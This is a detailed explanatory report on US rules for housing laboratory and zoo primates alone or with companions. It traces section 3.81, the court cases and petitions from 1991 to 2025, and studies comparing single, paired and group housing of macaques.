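| Before the study | The researcher proposes single housing | The committee | The approved proposal gives the scientific reason |
| Start | The monkey moves to its own cage, within sight and hearing of others | The facility carries out the approved proposal | The facility keeps a record of the exemption |
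| Month 7 | The monkey starts pulling out its hair | The veterinarian gives instructions for special attention | The exemption continues, with no extra committee review |
| Month 12 | The yearly review falls due | The committee | The committee reviews the scientific reason |
| Month 15 | The monkey falls ill and cannot use its food puzzles | The veterinarian exempts it from that part of the plan | The veterinarian records the medical reason and reviews it within 30 days |
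| Month 24 | The study ends | The facility returns to its ordinary plan | The scientific reason no longer applies |

The committee grants the scientific exemption as a body, so section 3.81 does not name a person who must sign it. No USDA official approves the exemption. A committee of three, the smallest the Act allows, can act with two members present.

USDA will inspect the laboratory at least twice during the study. An inspector can object if the proposal gives no reason for single housing or if the committee has missed its yearly review. If the paperwork is in order, the inspector has little basis in section 3.81 for insisting on a companion, even if the scientific reason looks weak.

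The committee has to review the exemption only once before the study ends. If the monkey were alone for the same two years because of a medical condition that was not permanent, the veterinarian would have to review the exemption about 24 times.

When the study ends, the laboratory must address the monkey's social needs again, perhaps by introducing it to another infected macaque. If the monkey attacks its partner, the veterinarian may judge it overly aggressive. The laboratory's plan can then provide for housing it alone under the exception for aggressive animals, this time with no fixed date for a review.

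## Lawsuits and petitions for a stricter US rule, 1991 to 2026

The 1985 law required USDA to set "minimum requirements" for primates' psychological well-being, and USDA mainly required each facility to write a plan. Animal protection groups have argued since the early 1990s that requiring a plan is not enough, because a facility that writes its own plan also sets its own minimum. USDA answers that the plan is only part of the rule, and that a rule for such varied animals has to leave room for judgement. Courts have heard the dispute several times but have often ruled on narrower questions, such as who may sue or whether USDA explained itself properly.

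### The district court's answer

The Animal Legal Defense Fund (ALDF), a US group that brings lawsuits on behalf of animals, won the first case in 1993. An appeal court set aside the ruling a year later because the plaintiffs had not shown standing, the right to bring a case. In US federal courts, a plaintiff must show that the defendant harmed them and that a ruling would probably remedy the harm. The ALDF sued again with new plaintiffs, and in October 1996 Judge Charles Richey of the federal district court in Washington held that section 3.81 was unlawful.

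Richey started from dictionary definitions of a standard, a definite level that an authority sets as a measure, and a minimum, the least amount allowed. He reasoned that section 3.81 sets no such level and leaves the content to each facility, guided at best by a veterinarian whom USDA does not control.

Richey's argument about social housing was probably stronger, because it used USDA's own findings. USDA had accepted that company is generally better for primates, but pointed to the harm it can do when animals are aggressive, ill or incompatible. Richey replied that this was a reason for exceptions to a requirement, and that USDA had given no reason for leaving the requirement out. He therefore found the rule "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for a decision an agency has not properly reasoned.

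The plaintiffs lost one claim, that USDA had given up on enforcing the Act. Richey plainly agreed that it had, but he held that courts have no power to review that sort of failure.

### A zoo visitor's right to sue

USDA appealed, and standing was again an issue. Outsiders rarely see inside laboratories, so they have trouble showing that a laboratory monkey's cage has injured them. But section 3.81 also covers zoos, which anyone can visit.

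One of the plaintiffs, Marc Jurnove, had spent his adult life working or volunteering for rescue organisations. Between May 1995 and June 1996 he went to the Long Island Game Farm Park and Zoo at least nine times. He saw a chimpanzee called Barney living alone, unable to see or hear another primate. A Japanese macaque called Samantha also lived alone, out of view of the other primates, and the only enrichment in her cage was a swing she did not use. Squirrel monkeys lived next to adult bears and seemed frightened of them. Jurnove repeatedly complained to USDA and sent photographs. USDA inspectors visited at least four times and found the zoo in compliance except on a few matters, such as the fencing.

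Three judges of the D.C. Circuit first held that Jurnove could not sue. In September 1998 the full court reversed that decision by seven votes to four. It reasoned that courts had long treated harm to a person's enjoyment of watching animals as a real injury if the person had seen those particular animals. The judges also thought USDA's rule had helped to cause the injury, because it seemed to permit what Jurnove had seen. Under the rule, a zoo with a written plan could still keep a primate alone, even out of sight and hearing of others if its own veterinarian approved. The inspectors had seen the animals on their visits and had not objected to how they lived, which was good evidence for this reading.

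### The appeal ruling of 2000

The court left the lawfulness of the rule to a new panel of three judges, who upheld it in February 2000 in *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Glickman*. The D.C. Circuit did not decide whether a duty to write a plan counts as a minimum requirement, though people often cite the case as settling that it does. The court wrote that it "need not decide" when performance standards alone could be enough, because this rule also contained engineering standards.

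Its best example was the table of cage sizes. This is a fair answer to the claim that USDA had set no minimum, since Congress seems to have been thinking mainly of space. But the table does nothing to meet the animals' social needs, because a monkey can lawfully be kept alone in a cage of the required size.

The judges also counted the provisions on enrichment, special attention and restraint as engineering standards. That term fits the hour of daily movement required for restrained monkeys, but not the duty to enrich a cage so that the animal can behave naturally, because the facility chooses how to meet that duty. USDA had wanted the paragraph on social needs to count as well, but the judges left it out of their list and dealt with it separately.

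On social needs, they accepted USDA's argument that the list of exceptions makes social grouping the "norm". They added in a footnote that it was hard to see what difference Richey's preferred version, a requirement with exceptions, would have made, since the exceptions would have had to be broad anyway. That version might have made a difference at the Long Island zoo. Inspectors who treated company as the norm should at least have asked which exception covered Barney, but on Jurnove's account, which USDA did not contest, their reports did not mention that several primates lived alone. An explicit requirement would have obliged the zoo to give a reason for housing each of them alone.

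The judges' remaining reason was that the evidence was mixed. Commenters had told USDA about fighting, disease and differences between species, and courts are especially reluctant to second-guess an agency about science. This reasoning is legally sound, but the judges had to decide only whether USDA's choice was reasonable, and a rule can be reasonable without being good. They also relied on a doctrine under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024, so a court considering the words "minimum requirements" anew might read them more independently, though older rulings based on the doctrine generally still stand.

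The judges conceded that Jurnove "may well be correct" that parts of the rule would be hard to enforce. They were somewhat reassured that USDA had begun to publish guidance.

### The 1999 draft policy

That guidance was the draft policy of July 1999. In 1996, after five years of enforcing section 3.81, APHIS had asked its inspectors how the rule was working. *Response Brief of Appellees* (Meyer and Garverman 2023), a court filing for groups that were suing USDA, cites APHIS's report on the survey. More than half of the inspectors thought the criteria in facilities' plans were not good enough for judging whether a facility was meeting them. APHIS still believed that flexibility was best for the animals, but it accepted that facilities did not necessarily know how to write an adequate plan and were confused about how inspectors would judge them.

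The draft named five elements that a plan had to address:

- social grouping
- the social needs of infants
- the structure of the enclosure and the surfaces in it
- opportunities to forage
- "manipulanda", meaning objects to handle

Under the draft, facilities were to house social primates with others "whenever possible", a phrase USDA had dropped in 1990. The draft ranked four kinds of housing, with a shared enclosure at the top, and a facility would have had to justify each step down. The SIV laboratory could still have asked to keep its monkeys alone, but it would have had to explain why contact through mesh, and then occasional contact, would not work.

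APHIS listed four acceptable reasons for giving an animal less than a shared enclosure: the animal's health and well-being, the needs of an approved experiment, a documented lack of compatible partners, and a short project, normally less than 60 days, that would end with the animal's death or departure. The third reason would have made the policy more lenient than it looks, because a facility that had run out of suitable monkeys could have kept one alone indefinitely, as long as it documented the lack of partners.

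Infants were normally to stay with their mothers until about the age when they would become independent in the wild. If staff had to raise an infant by hand, they were not to use methods likely to harm its later behaviour, such as restricting its contact with its own species.

Unlike a regulation, the policy would not have been binding. A facility that followed it would have been sure of meeting section 3.81. A facility that did not follow it might still have met the rule, and could have asked APHIS to approve its plan in writing.

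### What the primatologists objected to

The most useful criticism came from the American Society of Primatologists, the professional body for scientists who study primates. The society acknowledged that it was partly an interested party, since many of its members worked for facilities that USDA regulates. Its *Response to USDA Draft Policy on Environment Enhancement for Non-Human Primates* accepted that facilities must meet primates' social needs but objected to making a permanently shared enclosure the default.

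A low-ranking macaque in a small cage cannot get away from a dominant partner as it could in the wild. Two animals that never injure each other may still be a bad match if one is constantly stressed. The society thought that part-time company, or contact through mesh wide enough for grooming, might suit some animals better, and it knew of no published evidence that a shared enclosure was better than either. It also warned against copying natural groups too closely. Wild macaques live in groups with several adult males, but in captivity a low-ranking male may be killed if he doesn't have enough space to keep his distance.

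The society's most striking evidence was a 1998 study by Capitanio and Lerche of rhesus macaques with simian AIDS, in which living with other monkeys was the strongest predictor of an early death. But staff had formed most of the groups recently from animals that did not all know each other, often just before infecting them. The society itself treated the finding as a lesson about timing. The finding supports pairing monkeys well before an experiment at least as much as it supports keeping them apart.

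The society also worried about cost, because continuous contact through mesh could require hundreds of new or converted cages at a single facility. The draft also called for daily friendly contact with people for monkeys that had no adequate contact with other primates. Giving each of 100 monkeys five minutes a day would take more than eight hours, a full-time job, and would be dangerous with infected monkeys. The society doubted that every inspector knew enough about primate behaviour to apply the policy consistently, and suggested that USDA train a few specialists.

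It then proposed a ranking of its own.

| How the primate lives | APHIS's draft | The society's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Shares an enclosure with a compatible primate | Preferred | The plan explains when the facility uses it |
| Alone, with constant touch through mesh or bars | Needs a justification | The plan explains when the facility uses it |
| Alone, with scheduled periods of contact | Needs a justification | The plan explains when the facility uses it |
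| Alone, sees, hears and smells others but has little or no touch | Needs a justification, and daily contact with people | Needs an exemption from the veterinarian or committee |
| Alone, without continuous sight, sound or smell of others | Needs a justification, and daily contact with people | Needs an exemption from the veterinarian or committee |

The society's version was more relaxed about mesh and part-time company than the draft was, but it was stricter than the existing rule because it would have required an approved exemption for any monkey that could see and hear others but never touch them. APHIS could therefore have adopted a stricter rule on touch with the support of the scientists it regulated.

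The society also wanted the policy to cover species that spend little time in groups, such as orangutans and the small nocturnal primates called galagos. It argued that all primates have social needs, even if some do not need a permanent companion.

USDA never adopted the draft, on which the judges in Washington had partly relied. The ALDF, the Animal Welfare Institute and three individuals sued Ann Veneman, then Secretary of Agriculture, over this decision. According to the legal database animallaw.info, a district court refused to review the decision because it was not a final agency action. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that courts could review it, but in June 2007 it withdrew that opinion and dismissed the appeal for good.

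### Chimpanzee standards and the 2014 petition

The next attempt began with another part of the government, the National Institutes of Health (NIH). In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine reviewed the use of chimpanzees in NIH-funded research and recommended "ethologically appropriate" environments, by which it meant surroundings that promote, and do not merely allow, the full range of a chimpanzee's natural behaviour. An NIH working group turned this into ten recommendations on housing and care, and NIH accepted nine of them on 26 June 2013.

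Meyer and Garverman quote some of the details. Chimpanzees must have the opportunity to live in large, complex groups with several males and several females, "ideally consisting of at least 7 individuals". They should be able to climb at least 20 feet (6.1 metres), and they must have opportunities to forage and a varied diet that takes some effort to obtain. An inspector could measure the climbing height, as with any engineering standard, but the word "ideally" makes the group size less strict.

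In May 2014 the ALDF, the New England Anti-Vivisection Society (now called Rise for Animals) and two other groups petitioned USDA to write the NIH standards into its own rules for chimpanzees and to use them as a baseline for other laboratory primates, with changes for each species. The groups also asked for rules on how to recognise psychological distress and what facilities must do about it.

USDA published the petition a year later, along with questions for the public, in the Federal Register as *Petition To Develop Specific Ethologically Appropriate Standards for Nonhuman Primates in Research* (2015). One question was whether the facility's veterinarian, APHIS or both should decide if a facility's environment is appropriate. The answer would have determined how much difference any new standard made.

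APHIS received 10,137 comments. Of these, 7,232 supported the petition, 63 opposed it, and the rest dealt with other matters. These counts mostly reflect who chose to comment. The Laboratory Primate Advocacy Group, whose members had cared for primates in laboratories and elsewhere, pointed out that section 3.81 is circular, because plans must follow "currently accepted" professional standards and laboratories largely determine what those are.

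APHIS rejected the petition in October 2019, more than five years after receiving it. It disputed the complaint that the rule was too vague to enforce, noting that its inspectors had issued 161 citations involving section 3.81 from 2007 to 2015 and about 14 from 2016 to 2018. The average fell from about 18 a year to about 5, possibly because facilities had improved or inspectors had become less strict. APHIS's examples of violations included poor records, missing enrichment and neglect of animals that needed special attention, such as those living alone, but not failure to give a monkey a companion.

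### The case for flexible standards

USDA and the research institutions have a better case than the denial letter made. Perhaps their strongest argument is that a flexible rule can become stricter as professional standards change, without anyone amending it. For example, USDA has not rewritten section 3.81 since 1991, but a plan that treats single housing as normal no longer matches the *Guide*. If USDA had written a detailed standard in 1991, facilities might well still be following it. USDA took five years to refuse the petition, so it would be unlikely to revise a table of group sizes whenever the science changed.

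Fixed rules can also hurt the animals they are meant to help. A requirement that every monkey have a partner would pressure staff to keep a bad pair together, because separating them would create a violation. A requirement for groups with several males might suit chimpanzees but get macaques killed. Experienced primate researchers disagreed even about the preference for full-time pairs, which seemed obvious to the drafters of 1999. If the experts disagree, there is a case for letting the people who know the individual animals decide, provided they follow the literature and answer to a veterinarian.

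Research institutions also have to consider the experiments they keep the monkeys for. A new partner can change how long an infected monkey lives, and so change the result of the experiment. Congress told USDA not to interfere with the design of research. At the large primate centres, much of the money for new cages and staff would come out of public research budgets.

This is a good argument against precise numbers for all primates, but a weaker one against requiring a facility to justify each monkey that lives alone, because the facility would still make the choice. The variety of species also matters less in laboratories than in zoos. The Animal Legal Defense Fund's *Compelling the USDA to Protect Primates Used in Research* names macaques, marmosets and baboons as the animals affected, and separate standards for a few groups like these would be manageable.

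A flexible rule depends above all on inspection, because someone has to read the plan and look at the monkey to judge whether the plan is meeting the animal's social needs.

### Partial inspections

Eight months before it rejected the petition, APHIS had told its inspectors to do less of this at facilities accredited by AAALAC International. Accreditation is voluntary and has an annual fee, and most of the large research laboratories in the US have it.

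APHIS had publicly raised a related idea in January 2018, when it asked whether it should inspect facilities less often if they used outside certification. Most respondents wanted it to keep full responsibility for inspections. Some pointed out that AAALAC depends for its membership and most of its money on organisations that experiment on animals. In May 2018 APHIS announced that it would not set new criteria for considering outside certification when deciding how often to inspect.

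In February 2019 APHIS changed the content of inspections instead. According to the Fourth Circuit's *Rise for Animals v. Gary Washington* (2025), inspectors at accredited facilities were told to do a "focused" inspection of the animals, the buildings or the paperwork, and to choose a different one on the next visit. This would count as the yearly inspection that the Act requires. If inspectors found serious enough problems, they had to switch to a full inspection. According to an internal email, APHIS was taking "a low-key approach" and would not announce the change to outsiders.

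APHIS adopted the policy because inspectors had complained about their workload and it wanted to spend its limited resources on facilities where animals were at greater risk. That is sensible if accreditation is a good sign of low risk, but the groups that later sued alleged that accredited facilities had a higher rate of violations than others. Even if APHIS was right about the risk, the policy fits badly with a rule like section 3.81, because in a paperwork year an inspector could read that a plan provided for compatible pairs without seeing whether the monkeys were in pairs. Up to four years could pass before an inspector saw any of the animals.

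### The 2023 ruling on the petition

The public did not know about the policy when APHIS rejected the petition. In its denial letter, the agency said that inspectors "examine and document all areas of care and treatment", observe the animals and check the records. The ALDF and Rise for Animals sued in July 2020 to overturn the denial, and government lawyers repeated the statement to the court that October. The groups had heard a rumour of the new policy and used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the internal documents. In March 2021 the government told the court that it had to correct the statement.

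On 23 March 2023, Judge Julie Rubin of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland ruled for the groups in *New England Anti-Vivisection Society v. Goldentyer*. She held that the denial was arbitrary and capricious, mainly because USDA had based it on a false account of its own inspections. She wrote that the decision need only be reasoned, but "surely, it must be truthful". Elizabeth Goldentyer, who signed the letter, had since explained that she meant the inspection process as a whole, not each visit. Rubin did not accept this as support for the denial, because an agency has to defend a decision with the reasons it gave at the time.

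She also faulted USDA for its treatment of the comments. USDA had promised to analyse all of them, but in its denial it did not respond to the substance of any. In her view, USDA did not have to answer each comment, but it could not ignore 10,137 of them. She also found that the old citations did not prove the rule was enforceable, because they predated the new inspection policy. The symposium and voluntary guidance that USDA mentioned did not prove it either.

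However, Rubin rejected the groups' argument that USDA should have explained why it disagreed with NIH, which had found the existing rule insufficient for chimpanzees. Rubin found NIH's view persuasive but held that USDA had no duty to respond to it.

The ruling strongly criticizes USDA's conduct but does not decide whether section 3.81 is adequate. Rubin sent the petition back for a new decision and did not order a new rule. She wrote that she would have deferred to USDA if it had inspected properly, weighed the comments and explained itself honestly. USDA could therefore have refused the petition again with better reasons.

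It appealed instead to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland (case number 23-1556). According to *Clinic Fourth Circuit Response Brief Highlights USDA’s False Statement in Primate Standards*, from Harvard Law School's Animal Law and Policy Clinic, the government argued that Rubin had "misconstrued" the matter. The clinic, which represents the groups, filed its response in December 2023. As of July 2026, the ALDF's page on the case listed neither a result of the appeal nor a new decision on the petition. The wording on single housing was unchanged in May 2025, eleven years after the petition.

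### The 2025 ruling on inspections

The same two groups had filed a separate suit in April 2022 challenging the inspection policy itself. They argued that a partial inspection is not the yearly inspection that Congress required. To show standing, they relied on a provision that makes USDA publish its inspection reports. They said that inspectors who look at only part of a facility miss violations, so the published reports leave out information the groups have a right to.

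Rubin, who had ruled for them on the petition, dismissed this case in March 2024, and the Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal on 22 July 2025. The law requires USDA to publish reports of violations that its officials observe, and the appeal judges found it implausible to read this as a right to reports of every violation that exists. This seems correct given the wording, since USDA cannot publish what its inspectors never saw. The result is still awkward, because USDA has less to disclose when it inspects less.

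The Fourth Circuit did not decide whether partial inspections satisfy the Act, and its opinion is not a binding precedent. Somebody with a more direct injury could still raise the question again. In the 1994 case that the ALDF lost, one judge had suggested that a person who cared about particular laboratory animals before the lawsuit began might have such an injury. Jurnove could meet a test like that by visiting a zoo, but hardly anyone except the people who work with laboratory monkeys could meet it for those animals.

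## What studies of adult monkeys found about single, paired and group housing

In 1999, the American Society of Primatologists told USDA that it knew of no published evidence that sharing a cage all the time was better for a monkey than part-time company or contact through mesh. The isolation experiments of the 1960s were little help because they were on infants. Researchers have since studied adult macaques in all these kinds of housing, mostly at US primate centres, but most of the studies are small and few allow a clean comparison. They provide good evidence that living alone affects how adult macaques behave, and weaker evidence that it changes their immune systems.

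### The hunched posture

Routine records from the California National Primate Research Center show that monkeys living alone were withdrawn far more often than monkeys living in pairs. Staff watched every indoor rhesus macaque for five minutes a month, and Hennessy, McCowan and colleagues (2014) compiled the observations for 2009 in *Depressive-like behavioral response of adult male rhesus monkeys*. Staff recorded a monkey as withdrawn if it sat hunched for at least 30 seconds with its head below its shoulders and its eyes open, doing nothing else. Of about 1,800 monkeys, 129 did so at some point in the year. The rate was 18.9 percent among monkeys living alone and 0.9 percent among those in pairs. About 35 percent of the monkeys lived alone, so roughly 119 of the 129 were single and 10 were paired.

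These rates are approximate, because monkeys moved between kinds of housing during the year and staff saw some of them more often than others. But uneven counting alone is unlikely to produce a twentyfold gap.

The records may also have missed a lot, because the observers stood in full view of the monkeys. In a second study, Hennessy's group filmed 26 adult males with nobody in the room. Staff had just moved these males from large outdoor groups into single indoor cages for an unrelated experiment. In ten minutes of filming per monkey during the first week, 18 of the 26 sat hunched. If lying down and sleeping in the daytime also count, 23 of the 26 showed some depressive-like behaviour within two weeks. A technician with more than 30 years' experience saw little or none of this on entering the room. (The second study also dropped the 30-second minimum, so part of the increase comes from a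 looser definition.)

Three of the males showed no depressive-like behaviour, while three others showed it for more than half of the filmed time. Those that had reacted most emotionally to being separated from their mothers for a day as infants tended to do worse five to seven years later. The median time fell from 197 seconds in the first week of filming to 37 in the second. This drop may not mean that the males recovered, because more than half of another 23 males were still showing depressive-like behaviour between their seventh and fourteenth weeks alone.

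The study had no comparison group of males that moved indoors with a partner. The males moved indoors alone lost their companions, the open air and nearly all their space on the same day, so it is unclear how much of their reaction came from being alone.

### Pacing and self-biting

Other surveys counted repetitive behaviour and self-injury. *Stereotypic and self-injurious behavior in rhesus macaques* (Lutz, Well and Novak, 2003) assessed 362 individually housed monkeys at the New England Regional Primate Research Center and found at least one abnormal behaviour, most often pacing, in 321 of them (89 percent).

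*Recommendations for Abnormal Behaviour Ethograms in Monkey Research* gives the same figure, 89 percent (1,183 of 1,327), for the indoor monkeys in California, though many of those had company. The match may be partly luck, but pacing is so common in caged monkeys that counting the animals that ever do something abnormal probably can't distinguish one kind of housing from another.

Self-biting is rarer and more serious. In *Risk factors for self-injurious behavior in captive rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*, Jorgensen, Kinsey and Novak (1998) found it in 14 percent of 188 males living alone. In *Self-injurious behavior in male rhesus macaques*, Lutz classed almost 25 percent of the monkeys surveyed in a large colony as self-biters, and more than 10 percent wounded themselves. Horton's *Euthanasia of a macaque with self-injurious behavior in a visual neuroscience laboratory* (2026) gives a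 range of 5 to 25 percent for primate centres. The figures probably differ partly because some surveys count bites that leave no wound and others don't.

The surveys by Jorgensen's and Lutz's groups covered only monkeys that lived alone, so their evidence about housing comes from differences among those monkeys, not from comparisons with paired ones. In Jorgensen's survey, the monkeys that bit themselves had lived alone for longer than the others, had started younger and had changed cages more often. Lutz and colleagues also linked abnormal behaviour to living alone from early in life and for long periods, as well as to frequent blood draws and being raised in a nursery. *Molecular Pathways, Neural Circuits and Emerging Therapies for Self-Injurious Behaviour*, a review from 2025, adds to these factors the share of a monkey's first 48 months spent in a single cage. Upbringing therefore makes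 the surveys of adults harder to interpret too.

*Recommendations for Abnormal Behaviour Ethograms* cites earlier work in which monkeys that had lived alone for longer did more eye-poking, hair-pulling and self-biting, but less flipping and swinging. A single score for all abnormal behaviour could hide both effects because they go in opposite directions.

### Cause or selection

Colony records cannot by themselves show that living alone causes these problems, because facilities do not choose at random which monkeys live alone. *Environmental and host determinants of acute gastric dilatation in nonhuman primates*, a 2026 study of a stomach disorder in two macaque colonies, lists high aggression, a need for protection from other monkeys, and veterinary treatment among the reasons for single housing there. Hunching is a common sign of illness, so a facility that moves sick monkeys into single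 cages will find more hunched monkeys there even if living alone does them no harm.

Temperament could have a similar effect. Gottlieb, Capitanio and McCowan (2013), in *Risk factors for stereotypic behavior and self-biting in rhesus macaques*, found more repetitive movement in monkeys that scored low on gentleness and reacted actively to a strange person. Such monkeys may also be hard to match with a partner, which would make them more likely to live alone as well as to pace.

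Jorgensen's self-biters had changed cages more often, but staff may have moved some of them because they were biting. To avoid this problem, *A Rhesus Monkey Model of Non-suicidal Self-Injury*, which draws on records of 362 monkeys, counts something as a risk factor only if it came before the disorder. Even then, according to the paper, "strict causality cannot be evaluated", because the researchers study cases that arise on their own. In *Self-injurious behavior in rhesus macaques*, Novak (2021) set out to explain why only a small percentage of monkeys with apparently similar housing and backgrounds injure themselves, so living alone is probably one cause among several.

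However, selection is a poor explanation for the findings on the 26 filmed males. They went into single cages for an experiment, not because they had failed to get on with other monkeys.

### The same monkeys with and without a partner

A better way to deal with selection is to change a monkey's housing and observe the effect. Baker, Bloomsmith and colleagues (2014), in *Comparing options for pair housing rhesus macaques using behavioral welfare measures*, did this with 32 females and 16 males at two primate centres. They observed the monkeys for 1,260 hours, first alone and then with a partner in full contact, part-time contact and contact through a barrier. The order of these three arrangements varied from pair to pair.

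| Behaviour | Females | Males |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal behaviour | Fell with full or part-time contact; a weaker trend through a barrier | No reduction |
| Signs of anxiety | Lower with full or part-time contact, but not through a barrier | The same as in females |
| Inactivity | Higher through a barrier than with full or part-time contact | A trend towards less after full contact began |
| Friendly behaviour | Less through a barrier | Less through a barrier |
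| Fighting and threats | No difference | Similar with full and part-time contact; lower through a barrier than with part-time contact |

Each monkey was compared with itself, so differences in temperament between monkeys cannot explain the improvement. Single housing came first, though, so some of the improvement could have come from the monkeys getting used to the routine.

It matters that males' abnormal behaviour did not fall, because males show more of it than females. With only 16 males, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Another possible explanation is that company helps males mainly when something frightens them. *Temperament Predicts the Quality of Social Interactions in Captive Female Rhesus Macaques* (Pomerantz and Capitanio, 2021) describes an experiment in which males watched staff restrain other monkeys in the room for injections. The males showed less repetitive behaviour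 when they had a partner than when they lived alone.

The 2014 study also suggested that regularly separating pairs does them little harm, but the researchers had observed the part-time pairs only while the partners were together. In *Improved behavioral indices of welfare in continuous compared to intermittent pair-housing* (2020), Cassidy, Hannibal and colleagues also observed part-time partners while they were apart. They housed 24 females in both continuous and part-time pairs, with half starting in each arrangement. Part-time partners were together for about six hours a day and apart at night.

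When separated, the females were less active and scratched and groomed themselves more, which researchers take as a sign of anxiety. When reunited, they groomed each other more than full-time partners did. These signs are fairly mild, but they favour full-time pairing, at least for females. They also fit an older study, *Psychological Well-Being in Paired Adult Female Rhesus (Macaca mulatta)* (Eaton, Kelley and colleagues, 1994), which compared 12 pairs with 12 single females. According to Cassidy's group, the paired females strongly preferred to stay close to their partners, especially at night.

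### Threat, infection and stress hormones

Housing may also affect experimental results. Charbonneau, Amaral and Bliss-Moreau (2022), in *Social housing status impacts rhesus monkeys’ affective responding*, compared 22 adult males that had been healthy controls in one laboratory between 2001 and 2011. All had grown up in large outdoor groups. Indoors, six lived alone, and the others had a partner behind a grate, for part of the day or all the time.

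In one test, the researchers offered each male food beside an unfamiliar object, such as a toy snake. The single males took the food faster and more often than the others and made fewer facial expressions. Males with a partner behind a grate took the food more slowly than males with full contact.

Charbonneau and colleagues suggest that a monkey that ignores a toy snake and eats has blunted emotions, as depressed people can, but it might simply be calm. They had no observations from the home cages to check their explanation against. The results were also mixed. When the analysis included plain objects such as wooden blocks, housing no longer significantly affected how often the males took the food or how strongly they reacted. In a second test, in which a stranger stood near the cage, housing had no overall effect on the males' reactions, although the single males stayed further back when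 the stranger stared at them from 30 centimetres away.

A more serious problem is that all six single males belonged to one cohort and took versions of both tests that no other male took. The researchers analysed only comparable trials, but any other difference between that cohort and the rest could be mistaken for an effect of housing. If the effect is real, many older experiments on fear and the brain used abnormal monkeys as their normal baseline.

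Most of the evidence shows no clear effect of housing on monkeys' responses to vaccines. Pahar, Baker and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Social Housing Changes on Immunity and Vaccine-Specific Immune Responses*, moved 18 young males from outdoor groups into indoor cages. Six went straight into single cages, six kept a familiar partner throughout, and six had a partner for five weeks and then lived alone. All received a measles vaccine, and housing made no significant difference to their response.

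The researchers also tracked about 25 immune markers, mostly counts of particular cells. In three comparisons between the groups, only two markers changed over time in a way that depended on housing. Dividing B cells were lower after ten weeks in the males that still had partners. Soon after a move to a single cage, total CD8 cells, which kill infected cells, were higher in monkeys that came from groups than in those that came from pairs. With so many tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce about one such result per comparison.

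*Refinements in Clinical and Behavioral Management for Macaques on Infectious Disease Protocols* cites this experiment as evidence that even a short time with a partner can ease the move to a single cage. That may be true, since activated B cells stayed higher in the males that went straight into single cages. But the males that first had a partner also had five more weeks to get used to living in a cage, which could also explain the difference.

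The evidence that housing affects SIV infection is stronger. The same review describes a study by Guerrero-Martin and colleagues of pigtailed macaques, some of which had lived alone for about two months before infection. The monkeys housed alone had more virus in their blood. Their CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus attacks, fell about threefold, compared with a twofold fall in monkeys with company, which is closer to what happens in people. Results also varied more among the monkeys housed alone, so a laboratory that houses its monkeys this way may need more of them. However, the study used existing data, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

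This seems to conflict with the 1998 finding that rhesus macaques with simian AIDS died sooner if they lived with others. But most of those groups were new, whereas the pigtailed macaques had lived with the same one or two companions for about two months. It is plausible that familiar companions help an infected monkey and new ones harm it, though no single experiment has tested both.

A pair counts as social housing but is very different from a troop. In *Effect of Housing Conditions on Cortisol and Body Fat Levels*, Zijlmans, Meijer and colleagues (2021) measured the stress hormone cortisol in the hair of 32 female rhesus macaques at a Dutch primate centre. Of the females, 27 moved from groups of 15 to 40 into pairs, mostly with relatives. After more than half a year, their average cortisol had roughly doubled, from 24.0 to 49.3 picograms per milligram of hair, and it had risen in 25 of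 the 26 females in the analysis. The researchers expected body fat to rise with stress, but it did not change on average.

The other five females already lived in pairs and changed buildings at the same time. Their cortisol did not rise, so the move itself was probably not the cause. But the females that left groups lost space as well as companions. Each group had 72 square metres indoors and 250 outdoors, while most pairs had an enclosure of 2 square metres.

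It is also hard to tell how bad the new level was. The paper cites averages of 44.0 for females living semi-free and 110.3 for males living alone, but both come from other studies, and the monkeys in this study were female.

### The costs of company

Housing monkeys together has risks, and studies of pairs tend to understate them because they leave out the pairs that fail. Cassidy and colleagues excluded one of their 13 pairs after the females injured each other. Lee, Thom and Chu (2012), in *Comparing the relative benefits of grooming-contact and full-contact pairing*, began with 14 pairs of female long-tailed macaques that had lived peacefully on either side of widely spaced bars. Two pairs failed when the researchers gave them full contact, and the results cover only the other 12. Rhesus macaques are probably harder to match, since they had the lowest compatibility of the four species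 in Lee, Thom and Crockett (2005), *Factors predicting compatible grooming-contact pairings in four species of laboratory monkeys*.

Careful introductions seem to help. At the California centre, Pomerantz and Capitanio followed 20 pairs of females. Staff matched them on age, weight, history and, in recent years, temperament scores from infancy. The two females first lived side by side, separated by a solid panel for at least a day and then by a metal grate for about five days on average, before they had full contact. None of the pairs fought persistently through the grate.

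Females with similar scores for emotionality were friendlier to each other, and those with similarly nervous temperaments exchanged fewer signals of dominance and submission. The researchers watched only the first 15 minutes of each stage, so these results are weak evidence of how the pairs got on later.

Cassidy's group also argues that the absence of fighting is too low a standard for a good pair. They cite a study in which females had higher cortisol when they were in a poor relationship and also spent part of each day apart.

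Changing or losing a partner can also be stressful. The only female in the Dutch study that left a group to live with a stranger had a final cortisol level of 150.8 picograms, about three times the average for the others. Zijlmans and colleagues left her out of the cortisol analysis. Her high level may have been due to that particular partner. Three of the five females that had already lived in pairs also got unfamiliar partners, and average cortisol among those five did not rise.

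Repeated separation looks worse. Hennessy and colleagues describe an experiment in which male bonnet macaques, another group-living species, spent two days of each week away from their group and five days in it. After 13 to 15 weeks, they sat slumped and seemed to have lost interest in their surroundings. This matters for laboratories that split and reunite pairs to suit their experiments. The bonnet macaques always returned to the same companions. Pairing a monkey with a series of strangers could be even worse, because each introduction brings a new risk of fighting.

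### Contact through mesh

Protected contact, in which a barrier separates the monkeys, should allow grooming while preventing serious wounds, but the results for rhesus macaques are disappointing. In the 2014 comparison by Baker and colleagues, monkeys in protected contact showed no fewer signs of anxiety than when they lived alone, though there were modest improvements overall. Charbonneau's males were warier with a partner behind a grate than with full contact. In a conference abstract, *The relationship between environmental enrichment, temperament, and stereotypy in captive rhesus macaques*, Gottlieb, Maier and Coleman (2013) also concluded that grooming through a barrier may not be equivalent to sharing a cage.

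One possible reason is that a barrier makes it harder for neighbouring monkeys to groom each other but no harder to threaten each other, so close neighbours may get most of the hostility and less of the comfort.

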